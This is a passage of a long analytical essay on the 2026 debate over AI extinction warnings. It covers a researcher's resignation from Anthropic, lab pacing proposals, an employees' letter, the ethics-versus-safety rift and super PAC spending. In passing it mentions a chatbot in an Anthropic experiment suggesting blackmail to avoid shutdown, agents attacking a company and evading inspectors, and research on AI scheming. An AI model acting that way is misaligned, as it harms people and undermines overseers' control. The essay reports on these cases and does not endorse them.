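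Coxon's complaint was narrower than the headlines. He thought the labs' safety work was inadequate for companies under such competitive pressure, but Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that he did not call it fake. He argued that researchers could see the hazards but carried on because they expected a rival to move faster if they stopped. He also told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors. If he had only wanted attention, he would have had a reason to allege something worse.

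Coxon said he had been at Anthropic for four months and would have needed six for any of his shares to vest. If his grant had been worth $4 million and vested evenly over four years, he would have received the first $500,000 by staying another two months. Anthropic's valuation roughly doubled between June and its stock-market debut in November, and Alexander thinks Coxon probably lost millions in total. Unlike Kokotajlo, who risked shares he had already earned but eventually kept them, Coxon gave up his shares permanently.

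The lost shares are the strongest evidence in this case against the advertising theory. Coxon no longer had a stake in Anthropic's share price, and he could have had one by waiting until November. He may have kept shares from his time at OpenAI, but accusing OpenAI of gambling with people's lives would be a strange way to promote them. A career motive is harder to rule out, because he gained hundreds of thousands of followers within hours and a campaign group might well want to hire him. Stanciuc reports that Coxon was leaving the industry altogether, so what he does next will be some evidence of his motives.

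He spoke on the day he left, as the silence account would predict. He also made that account's main claim himself. In posts reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), he wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear in private. He accused both companies of playing down the power of what they were building, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). If he is right, the labs understate what critics accuse them of exaggerating. But he was reporting private conversations, and he named nobody.

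### Colleagues agree

The next day, a colleague named Hubinger confirmed part of it under his own name. He wrote that Coxon was correct and that people at Anthropic really did believe AI could kill everyone. According to Stanciuc, Hubinger defended the company's efforts but admitted that it still had no plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on course to find one.

Hubinger said publicly that his company, which is known for its caution, has no plan for its most important safety problem. The admission is poor advertising, because it is much less likely to impress investors than a company's fear of its own technology. Hubinger presumably had a large financial stake in the company, and he kept his job after speaking. His case therefore also counts against a strong version of the claim that money and career concerns keep insiders silent.

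Another Anthropic safety researcher, Joe Benton, had left two weeks before Coxon. Singh (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development* that Benton accused AI companies of "underinvesting in safety" and planned to work on independent evaluations. Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano, who left OpenAI in 2021 to found an alignment non-profit, supported Coxon. Christiano said he now saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

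Benton and Christiano had careers in AI safety, and such careers depend on the problem seeming important. But they agreed with people who still worked in the labs and had different interests. This makes it harder to find one motive that explains why they all agreed, although their agreement isn't fully independent, since they belong to a small field where many people know each other.

### The charges against Coxon

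Townhall (2026), a conservative site, argued that funded advocates had arranged Coxon's public resignation. It said the resignation was clearly planned because Coxon had given the Wall Street Journal an exclusive. Within 15 minutes of his announcement, three well-known advocates had reposted it: Kokotajlo, Nathan Calvin of Encode AI and Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network. The fourteenth person to repost it was Max Nadeau, who works at Coefficient Giving, one of Moskovitz's philanthropic organisations. Parker Thayer, a researcher at the Capital Research Center, called the episode the apparent start of a sophisticated public-relations operation to help Democrats regulate AI. When the television host Bret Baier asked Coxon whether he had worked with any third parties, Coxon replied, "Not at all."

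The reposts are some evidence that people knew in advance, since Coxon's account had previously attracted almost no engagement. They are weak evidence of anything more, because someone about to give up his job might tell a few friends, and people who campaign about AI for a living would share such a resignation whoever had planned it. Messages about the wording or timing, a payment, or the promise of a job would be much better evidence, and would also show that Coxon's denial was false.

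Townhall also reports that Coxon received a $20,000 scholarship in 2022 from Good Ventures, Moskovitz's foundation. This claim comes from Coxon's critics and is uncertain until it can be confirmed in the foundation's own grant records. Even if it is accurate, $20,000 in 2022 is a very small inducement to give up far more in 2026. The scholarship would be better evidence of how he came to be worried. It was for students interested in the long-term future, so he was probably sympathetic to these arguments before he entered a lab. That would make him a less independent witness than an engineer who arrived with no opinion and was alarmed by what he saw.

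Accounts differ on how long Coxon worked at Anthropic. Fortune's headline gives three years "at the lab", but the article makes clear that this covers both companies. Coxon says it was four months. Jordan Schachtel, in a post quoted by Townhall, says it was less than two, citing a photograph of Coxon at a conference on 8 July. It would take an employment record, rather than a photograph from one day, to establish when he started work.

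The difference matters less than his critics suggest. In both accounts, he left before the six months were up and so lost his shares. If he had been at Anthropic for under two months, he would be a less reliable source on the company and would have misstated a simple fact about himself. But a shorter stay wouldn't affect what he had learned at OpenAI, or Hubinger's agreement.

Townhall also calls frightening people about AI a "genius marketing tactic" for the companies, which fits badly with its first charge. A campaign to regulate those companies "into oblivion", in Thayer's phrase, would be a disaster for their shareholders, including Moskovitz, who owns shares in Anthropic. Different people could hold the two theories, and a company might profit from a warning that wasn't meant to help it. But Coxon's resignation can't be good evidence both that he was promoting AI and that he was trying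 to destroy the industry.

### Amodei's essay

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September, four days after Coxon resigned. He said he had changed his mind about slowing down because AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, as it was helping to build its own successors, and because OpenAI's agents had attacked another company in July. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over the whole internet and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

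His plan had three steps. First, labs would give outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's. Anthropic promised to do this regardless of what other labs did. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, the governments of those countries would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments. Altman also promised to admit evaluators, in a statement quoted in Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026).

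Self-interest explains the details of Amodei's plan to pace AI development better than it explains the worry behind it. Amodei wrote that coordination would give labs time for safety work without "sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States’ lead in AI". He also backed tighter limits on advanced chips for China and action against the unauthorised copying of models, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, which noted that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares.

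An agreement among the leading firms could even raise their profits. If each lab spends $10 billion on a new model every six months because its rivals do, an agreement to wait a year between models would save each lab $10 billion annually without any of them falling behind. Competition law exists partly to stop companies from making such agreements, and Amodei acknowledged that some forms of coordination would be legally difficult without government support. A sincere person who wanted to slow AI down without giving someone else the lead would propose much the same thing, so we can't infer his motive from the second step.

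The use of evaluators is stronger evidence of whether a lab's warnings are sincere. People with an employee's access could discover and report that the lab had broken its promises, and a lab that talked about danger only for show would have little reason to invite that risk during a share sale. The strength of this evidence will depend on what the evaluators can publish.

### The employees' letter

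Lab employees had already used the phrase "pacing the frontier" in an open letter on 28 July, six weeks before Coxon resigned. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wanted the ability to slow down but did not yet ask anyone to do so. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* lists Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google's head of AI safety among the signatories. Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed the letter. Fortune (2026) counted more than 1,200 names a day later, and the total eventually passed 1,300.

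Support differed sharply between companies. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces first-day estimates by Andrew Trask, who divided each company's number of signatories by its number of employees on LinkedIn.

| Company | Signatories | Employees | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

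Anthropic's staff were the most likely to sign, and a critic could point out that their shares were about to go on sale. But worried people are also more likely to choose to work at Anthropic, and its staff could sign knowing that their chief executive had. Google's employees might have been more hesitant because Google had not endorsed the letter in the way its two rivals had. All of these explanations predict the same ranking of the companies, so we can't tell from the percentages which are right. Nor do the low totals show that most staff were unconcerned, since the count was taken on the first day and many employees, in jobs such as sales, may never have seen the letter.

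The anonymous signatures are easier to interpret. A copy of the list by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, shows that 267 of the first 1,134 signatories, nearly a quarter, withheld their names. Anyone who signed to build a public reputation would have wanted to be named. Some may have disliked publicity, but the number is striking for a cautious letter that two of the main employers had endorsed. Still, 867 people gave their names, whereas only one current lab employee had done so on the 2024 "Right to Warn" letter. Its signatories were demanding protections from the companies, so it was riskier to sign. People's fear of speaking evidently varies with what their employer thinks of the message.

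Anthropic's flotation could provide a cleaner test of whether money affects who warns. Companies usually make employees wait some months after a flotation before selling their shares. Once Anthropic's staff have sold, those who kept quiet to protect their shares will have less to lose by speaking, and any who gave warnings to raise the price will have less reason to continue. If staff who have sold become more vocal, that would support the view that financial interests keep people quiet. If they lose interest in extinction risk, the critics will have much better evidence than they have now.

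## Whether extinction warnings crowd out present harms and other voices

Many AI ethics scholars worry about what extinction warnings displace, and would object to them even if the lab employees giving them had sold all their shares. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026), the science writer Philip Ball accepts that Coxon and Hubinger spoke in good faith, but thinks the public should worry more about fraud, AI-generated child pornography, copyright violations and political deepfakes, which he says urgently need laws.

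### Competing for attention

The harms that AI ethics scholars study are often too small to make the news but serious enough to ruin someone's life. Jasleen Chaggar of Big Brother Watch, a British civil-liberties group, gave examples in Prospect's *Letters* (2026). Supermarkets have accused innocent shoppers because of facial-recognition errors. An NHS algorithm for liver transplants favoured older patients and repeatedly passed over young people. Some people lost their housing benefit after software flagged them as possible fraudsters, partly because of their age or number of dependants.

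Fixing present harms, such as wrongly suspended benefits, takes newspaper space, legislators' time and officials who understand the software, all of which are scarce. Extinction risk has an advantage in competing for them, because a 1 percent chance of killing eight billion people is equivalent, on average, to 80 million deaths, and no number of wrongly suspended benefits can match that. If everyone ranked problems this way, present harms would be put off until someone had made superintelligence safe. Roytburg and Miller call this "deferred justice". Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, made a similar objection in an interview quoted in Belshaw's *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism*. She said that waiting for a threat to "the most privileged person in the entire world" implies that the people AI is already harming don't matter yet.

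Bender has made this case since 2023. She wrote a statement on the pause letter, dated 31 March that year, with Timnit Gebru and two others. The four had also worked together on "Stochastic Parrots", a well-known paper on the dangers of large language models. In August, she and the sociologist Alex Hanna published an essay in Scientific American, "AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype". According to Bristow and colleagues, ethics scholars also felt that the other side had been better at recruiting students and getting allies into influential positions, and had managed to "hijack" the conversation. Some had suffered professionally for raising algorithmic harms, often at companies that now profess concern about safety.

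Bender told the BBC in May 2026 that AI companies were saying "look over here" while environmental destruction and the exploitation of workers continued (Tech Policy Lab, *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says*, 2026). In November, as Anthropic's shares began trading, she warned that hype was steering regulators towards hypothetical risks (The Seattle Focal, *UW's Emily Bender*, 2026). Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford's institute for AI ethics, told The Irish Times that she thought doom forecasts did more harm than good (*If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030*, 2026). But she doesn't regard the technology as safe, and she compared AI executives to the bankers of 2008, who gambled mostly with other people's lives.

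### Who gets asked, and about what

A broadcaster who wants to know whether AI will kill everyone will probably invite someone who has built AI. In his Prospect essay, Ball criticises the BBC's Newsnight, where the presenter could only reply "Wow. Oh my god." when Hinton endorsed Hubinger's estimate. He also notes that nobody seemed curious about how Hubinger had arrived at the number, and he quotes Bender's complaint about "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". If Newsnight had asked why someone lost their housing benefit, a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks would have counted for little, and the experts would have been welfare lawyers, statisticians and the claimant.

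Like Seymour, some AI ethics scholars complain that talk of extinction shifts blame from companies to their products. *AI破滅論と『終末ファシズム』、そしてアポカロプティミストとして生きること* (yomoyomo, 2026), a Japanese column, quotes Gebru's comparison with a collapsed bridge, where people ask who built it so badly and whether it had its permits and inspections, not why it decided to fall. Ball quotes the linguist Brigitte Nerlich, who noticed that an outside report on the July attack by OpenAI's agents described the agents as "coordinators" and "recruiters" but did not describe OpenAI as a principal investigator with standards to meet.

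Gebru's comparison with bridges works better for liability than for engineering. Unlike a bridge, an AI agent can look for ways around its inspectors, so anyone trying to prevent another attack needs to know what the agents did as well as who failed to stop them.

Many AI ethics scholars decline to argue about the probability of extinction. In their view, someone who puts the risk at 0.1 percent instead of 10 percent has still accepted that the main question is what AI will do, while these scholars would rather ask what companies are doing with it. In *Resistance Isn't Denialism* (2026), Bender says that people like her are "refusing to accept the premise", and she rejects the idea that they are frightened, badly informed or engaged in wishful thinking.

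Whether AI systems can escape human control is a factual question, and it is the one on which the two communities disagree most. Scholars can reasonably refuse a question whose premise is false, such as when a bridge will decide to fall, but if they refuse to discuss this one, an undecided listener learns nothing about it from them.

### The reply from AI safety

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician whose sympathies are mostly with AI safety, expected to find each community telling the other to be quiet. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024), he reports that the demands came overwhelmingly from AI ethics. From the safety side he found little more than a few snide remarks by Yudkowsky and some comparisons between the two sides' concerns. Hinton, for example, called being replaced by smarter machines a more serious threat than discrimination, "even though bias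 and discrimination are happening now and need to be confronted urgently". Häggström accuses Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres of leaving out the quoted clause when they cited Hinton.

This asymmetry is weaker evidence of goodwill than it seems, because people a government already listens to gain little by asking others to be quiet. Bristow and colleagues also report complaints from ethics scholars that safety advocates had dismissed their concerns as "pet issues".

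Häggström's more important argument is that the distraction complaint depends on whether the danger is real. Whittaker has called the danger a "ghost story". If she is right, work on it is wasted, but if she is wrong, discouraging that work could be disastrous. *Big bang, low bar* replies to a Nature editorial that told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". It makes the related point that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before it deserves attention.

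On that principle alone, present harms always rank below extinction risk. But people can accept it and still divide their effort between the two, because the first official to investigate benefits that were wrongly suspended may achieve more than the thousandth person to work on superintelligence.

Häggström also complains that AI ethics scholars rarely explain why they reject the arguments for extinction risk, and that the explanations they do give tend to be unsound. His example is a debate in which he spoke. He suggests that some scholars began by joking about the Terminator films to seem sensible and eventually convinced themselves. He also suggests that people used to thinking about privileged and marginalised groups struggle with a danger that would kill everybody equally. He admits that this is speculative, and it is no better as evidence than guesses about why lab executives talk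 of extinction.

He wants the two communities to unite against "accelerationists", who think excessive caution is the greater danger and want AI companies left alone. To make that easier, he advises safety advocates to talk less about the trillions of people who might live in the distant future and more about the risk to people alive now. Some on the left already combine the two concerns. In *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, published in the progressive magazine The Nation, Futrelle (2026) told readers to be afraid and called for aggressive regulation. Bristow and colleagues note that both communities support many of the same policies.

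### Is concern a fixed quantity?

The distraction argument assumes that attention to one danger reduces attention to another. Häggström points out that extinction warnings could either reduce or increase attention to AI ethics. If people have a fixed amount of attention for AI's effects on society, any extra attention to AI safety must be taken from AI ethics. But the warnings might also make people take AI's effects more seriously in general, and AI ethics might then get more attention than it had before.

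He cites two early attempts to find out. Grunewald looked at several indicators of attention and resources for AI ethics after the open letters of spring 2023, and found that they rose substantially over the rest of the year. But GPT-4 had also just come out and made everything about AI more popular, so AI ethics could have grown while its share of attention fell. If interest in AI triples while interest in AI ethics doubles, the share going to ethics falls by a third. In Friedrich's experiment, which avoids this problem, people who first read about AI safety concerns gave more support to addressing AI ethics problems.

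Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran a much larger test, with 10,800 people in three online experiments between February and June 2024. The first included 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five headlines with short introductions, all on either AI's existential risk, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone would not affect the results.

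Participants then rated several possible outcomes of AI on whether AI could cause them ("capability"), how probable they were within ten years ("likelihood"), and how significant they would be if they happened ("impact"). If extinction stories distract people, those who read them should rate immediate harms lower.

| Effect of the extinction headlines on ratings of | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
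|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people more worried about existential harm but generally not less worried about immediate harm. In the first experiment, they made people slightly more worried about immediate harm too. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so even if all were false, three or four would be expected to pass the usual significance test by chance. After they corrected for this, only the first experiment's two results and the third experiment's +0.25 remained clearly significant.

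The exception is a fall of 0.42 points, in the second experiment, in how significant people thought immediate harms would be. It narrowly missed statistical significance after the correction. The third experiment, meant partly to check this result, found no fall. The simple average of the two results is a drop of about 0.15 points on a ten-point scale, so a small distraction effect is still possible. The experiments also differed slightly, since people in the second rated one randomly chosen immediate harm and people in the third rated them all.

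Participants considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones whatever they had read, but they rated the two about equally significant if they happened. Few people would equate the death of everyone on Earth with those immediate harms, so many participants may not have taken the existential scenarios literally.

### Why readers' concern doesn't settle it

The LessWrong post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* cites the experiments as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful in a University of Zurich press release, where she said that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" reduce alertness to present problems.

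Participants rated each harm separately, so they could give every harm ten out of ten. A legislature can't give every harm its full attention. Suppose a committee spends 20 days a year on AI, all of them on present harms, and voters then start to worry about extinction without worrying less about anything else. If the committee gives 8 of its 20 days to superintelligence, present harms lose 40 percent of their time. If it also extends its work on AI to 30 days, present harms get 22 days, 2 more than before. Both outcomes are compatible with Hoes and Gilardi's results.

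The experiments also did not reproduce the way news stories compete for space. An editor who runs an extinction story usually drops something else, perhaps a report on facial recognition in supermarkets. In the experiments, reading about extinction did not displace such a report, because the control group read nothing. The extinction group also saw five headlines only once, whereas the coverage in September 2026 went on for weeks.

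Politicians' attention can also shift when voters' concern does not. After the November elections, Bender and Hanna complained of this in *Don't Drink the BAAJA Blast* (2026), an episode of their podcast Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000. They said that voters had rejected data centres, and that leading Democrats had responded by getting closer to the technology industry and to what the hosts call "AI safety" grifters. Bender and Hanna are committed opponents of those groups, but a survey of voters would miss the shift they describe. Counting hearings, bills and regulators' staff before and after September would provide better evidence, especially if researchers also counted laws that serve both causes, such as rules requiring independent audits.

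According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, Coefficient Giving has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on very advanced AI. Most of that money probably wouldn't have gone to research on biased software otherwise, because effective altruist donors were looking for ways to prevent catastrophes, though critics can fairly call the result an imbalance. Competition for people is more plausible than competition for money. Applications to MATS, a programme that trains safety researchers, rose about twentyfold in three years, and a student who joins it can't spend the same months studying welfare algorithms.

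Extinction warnings may also compete poorly for the public's attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argued that campaigns centred on extinction had not produced sustained mobilisation, and that concern rose more when people heard about jobs, relationships and mental health. They wrote ten months before Coxon's resignation, so their claim about mobilisation may be out of date. If those other topics still raise more concern, campaigners who want to slow AI down have a practical reason to talk about present harms.

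### Two networks of researchers

Roytburg and Miller tried to measure how often safety and ethics researchers work together, since collaboration makes attention easier to share. They started with 102,329 conference papers on machine learning, language processing and AI's social effects. They kept papers that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to discard irrelevant ones. They classified papers that matched only safety keywords as pure safety, those that matched only ethics keywords as pure ethics, and those that matched both as mixed. They classified authors the same way, by adding up their papers.

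They then took the 4,564 authors with more than one paper in the collection and linked any two who had written a paper together. In this network, 83.1 percent of links were between people in the same community. The figure would have been about half if people had chosen co-authors without regard to field, so the separation is considerable. Chains of five or fewer links connected 16.9 percent of pairs made up of one safety and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5 percent when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels at random.

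But the two communities look much less separate given another figure in the same paper: 51 percent of the 4,564 authors were mixed, meaning that their papers matched keywords from both lists. The published percentages fit a calculation with only two groups, so Roytburg and Miller seem to have either left out the mixed authors or assigned each of them to a side. Two papers picked at random from the collection would have had a 59 percent chance of coming out as mixed, not much more than the observed share. Keywords are a crude guide, since a safety researcher who once wrote about fairness counts as mixed, but many people evidently publish on both subjects.

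The links between the communities also depend on a few people. The best-connected 1 percent of authors, about 46 people, were on 58 percent of the shortest chains between safety and ethics researchers, and Roytburg and Miller call the connection extremely fragile. However, the figure was still 52.9 percent when the safety and ethics labels were shuffled. A small number of prolific authors connect the whole network, including researchers within each field, and they are only slightly more important to the links between safety and ethics than that alone would suggest.

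Removing the 400 best-connected authors raised the share of links within a community from 83.1 to 90.7 percent. So if a few dozen senior people fell out over extinction risk, collaboration could suffer noticeably, though so could collaboration on almost any other subject.

Co-authorship is a demanding test, because people can read and cite each other's work without writing together. The study also left out preprints (papers posted online before peer review), forum posts and most company reports. Some of the most insular safety research appears only in these sources, so the full separation may be greater than it appears from the conference papers.

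### Forum posts and peer review

AI safety researchers often publish on forums because they think they have little time. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier "is like three years in the rest of the world". A post on LessWrong can get detailed comments the same day. In 2023, Krueger listed the reasons that safety researchers outside universities gave for avoiding machine-learning conferences. They said that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, that they did not know how to write that kind of paper, or that they were too busy and nobody wanted to do it.

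The first reason is the most worrying for anyone who wants critics to find mistakes. Conference reviewers have to read a paper and can reject it, and they may know nothing about the author's circle, whereas forum readers are mostly people who already find the subject important. Transformer reports complaints from language researchers that newcomers to interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, "reinvent" existing methods because they don't engage with the usual venues.

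Outsiders who want to object also face obstacles. Anyone can read the AI Alignment Forum, the more selective offshoot of LessWrong, but to become a member a person must earn "significant trust" from existing members, which is possible by posting a lot of good work on LessWrong. The moderators say that working on alignment professionally is not enough. An ethics scholar who rejects the community's premises would have to write there for months to gain the same standing as the people he or she is criticising. Criticism published elsewhere can still reach the community. One group of academics compared research on "scheming", in which AI systems secretly pursue their own aims, with the over-interpreted studies of ape language in the 1970s. They argued that a small, close-knit set of authors was prone to see rogue behaviour where there might be none.

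Peer review has serious faults too. Reviewers are unpaid and overworked, and enough of them have had ChatGPT write their reviews that ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, has condemned the practice. A safety researcher who submits to a conference on fairness may also face reviewers who consider extinction a distraction, much as machine-learning reviewers once considered it science fiction. A journal article that answers a forum post may appear after the post's author has moved on to a different argument. Researchers in both communities put preprints online, which shortens the delay, but nobody is obliged to respond to a preprint.

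Frontier labs also screen what their researchers publish, and neither community controls that screening. A former OpenAI employee described to Transformer an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who checked papers and blog posts for unflattering implications. Another former researcher there said that claims about how good AI would be faced "a much, much lower bar" than claims about its downsides. If these accounts are accurate, the company's review holds back evidence that both communities need about biased or uncontrollable models.

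## What platforms and paid campaigns amplify

A claim about AI can pass a lab's review and still reach few people. On X, YouTube and TikTok, who sees a post depends largely on software predictions of how people will react to it, and an angry reply usually counts as a reaction.

Suppose two people post about AI extinction, and 1,000 people see each post. The first writer puts the risk between 2 and 20 percent and explains why it is hard to estimate. Thirty people like the post and two reply. The second writes that anyone who denies the danger is a paid liar, which gets 30 likes and 30 angry replies. If the platform shows a post to 20 new people for every reaction, the first post reaches 640 more people, then about 410, and stops spreading at roughly 2,800 views. The second reaches 1,200 more, then 1,440, and keeps growing until it runs out of people who care. Both posts get the same number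 of likes, so the difference comes from the opponents' replies. A post calling everyone who fears extinction a cultist would spread just as well.

Drew Spartz, who makes YouTube videos about AI safety, made one about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested it could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video initially flopped. It reached 10 million views after Spartz changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder", based on a detail buried in Anthropic's paper, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026).

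### Experiments on ranking

The best evidence about how platforms rank posts comes from party politics. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Smitha Milli and colleagues compared the posts Twitter's algorithm chose for 806 users in February 2023 with those they would have seen in chronological order. Among political posts, 62 percent of the algorithm's choices expressed anger, compared with 52 percent in the chronological feed, and 46 percent were hostile to the other political side, compared with 38 percent. Users did not prefer the political posts the algorithm chose.

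It is less clear how much this changes people. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi et al., 2025) used a browser extension to move hostile political posts up or down in the X feeds of 1,256 people for ten days. Their feelings towards the opposing party shifted by about two points on a 100-point scale. But *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier et al., 2026) found that switching X users between the algorithmic and time-ordered feeds for seven weeks had no significant effect on hostility between parties.

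Platforms may amplify posts about AI risk differently from posts about party politics, because every post about party politics already has opponents, whereas most people had no side on AI extinction in 2023. There seems to be no comparable audit of how any platform ranks posts about AI risk.

The closest thing to a direct measurement is *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026), which analyzes more than 10,000 posts on X. Johnston runs the Midas Project, a watchdog that wants more oversight of AI companies. He searched for attacks on AI safety advocates, identified dozens of accounts making them, and sorted the posts into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult". All nine became much more common after Coxon resigned. The loudest accounts included some tied to the White House, the AI industry and its political groups, as well as some commentators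 with no known ties to any of them.

Johnston chose the accounts because they were making these attacks, so his analysis can't show what share of the whole discussion came from them or whether X's ranking favoured them. A similar search for people promoting Coxon's posts would also have found well-connected advocates, as Townhall did.

### Votes and guests

Forum voting probably rewards different posts than X does. On LessWrong, readers' votes affect how prominently a post appears, and votes from users with high scores count for more. Insults may do badly there, while long, carefully hedged posts may do well if readers like their conclusions. The forum lets readers vote separately on whether a comment is good and whether they agree with it, which should help, but only if they keep the two judgements separate.

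Early votes can also influence later ones. In *Social Influence Bias* (2013), Muchnik, Aral and Taylor randomly gave some of about 100,000 comments on a news-sharing site a positive or negative vote as soon as they appeared. A positive vote made the next reader 32 percent more likely to vote positively and raised final scores by 25 percent on average. Later readers largely offset the negative votes. The comments weren't about AI, but the result suggests that a high score partly depends on how the first person voted.

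Debate programmes need guests who disagree. In April 2026, after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house, Shapira used X to invite anyone who blamed AI safety advocates for the attack to come on Doom Debates. People who thought the advocates had only been a bit careless had little reason to reply. Steven Balik, a short seller with a large following, accepted. He and Shapira found some common ground after about 45 minutes, but the published episode opens with a more heated exchange from near the end, in which Balik calls Yudkowsky an "esoterrorist".

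Short interviews also favour people who can make a point quickly. Singal observes that the industry's spokesmen are better trained for television than the rationalists, who usually argue at much greater length than they need to.

### The super PACs

Leading the Future, a super PAC that wants light federal regulation of AI, launched in August 2025. A super PAC is an American political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, provided it doesn't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future's donors include the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which gave $50 million, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, who gave $25 million.

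Public First launched months later to support candidates who want stricter rules. Amodei gave it $1 million, according to federal filings reported in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). Anthropic gave millions to an associated non-profit on condition that the money did not go towards elections. That condition may matter less than it seems, because paying for a group's other work can free the rest of its money for campaigns.

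NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, published after the November elections, has the most recent figures for the two networks. Public First reported its total itself.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Midterm spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Spending on Alex Bores | $8 million against | $15 million in support |
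| Candidates elected | 41 of 48, with two races uncalled | 10 of 17 |

Bores wrote New York's AI law and then ran for Congress. The safety-minded side spent nearly twice as much on his race as its opponents did, but he lost the Democratic primary in June. He later said the spending had drawn attention to AI as an issue, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

Many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats, so its better record doesn't show that its message was more popular. By late October, AI super PACs had put only 5 percent of their direct spending into contested general-election races. Observers told Sledge that the industry had realised how unpopular it was. Leading the Future gave another explanation, according to TechCrunch reporting cited in UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*. It said money had more effect in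 primaries, where spending could make candidates better known and shape their approach to AI.

Candidates did not always agree with the groups that paid for advertisements supporting them. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the governorship of Florida and publicly supported state AI rules that the group's funders opposed.

Brockman had been expected to give another $25 million in early 2026. In June he told OpenAI's staff on Slack that he had no plans to give more and felt terrible about how much of a distraction the super PAC had become. This became public only when the New York Times reported it on 30 September (Stan, 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*). Employees had criticised the first donation as an attempt by OpenAI's leaders to block regulation, and some later pooled more than $200,000 for another opposing super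 PAC, the Guardrails Alliance.

OpenAI says that Brockman gave the money in a personal capacity and that no outside political group represents the company. Its critics are unconvinced. Obsolete's *OpenAI Says It’s Not Responsible for the Leading the Future Super PAC* quotes a Washington policy strategist who says congressional offices routinely describe the super PAC's demands as OpenAI's. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, helped set up the super PAC but says he is not involved in running it. Even if OpenAI's account is accurate, a politician who believes the super PAC speaks for the company has a reason to be careful.

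Filings don't always show where political money ends up. Sledge found, according to Bot Mutiny's summary, that over $30 million of Leading the Future's spending had passed through newly created companies in Delaware. This broke federal disclosure rules, one watchdog alleges.

### Paying creators

Leading the Future's non-profit arm, Build American AI, paid social-media creators for posts. Its marketing agency tried to recruit journalists, including Taylor Lorenz, who covers influencers and wrote about the offer in WIRED. The Tech Oversight Project's *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network Pushed Deceptive, Unethical Influencer Ad* (2026), a press release by a critic of the industry, reproduces parts of her article. Agencies offered deals such as $5,000 for a TikTok video warning that China might win the AI race. A sample script had the creator say "I just learned"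 about the threat.

Two parenting influencers in an earlier phase of the campaign labelled their posts as advertisements but didn't say who had paid for them. The Insider's Russian-language article *Американская НКО оплатила кампанию в соцсетях в поддержку ИИ* found that another influencer had since edited her post to name Build American AI. OpenAI and Palantir denied funding the group.

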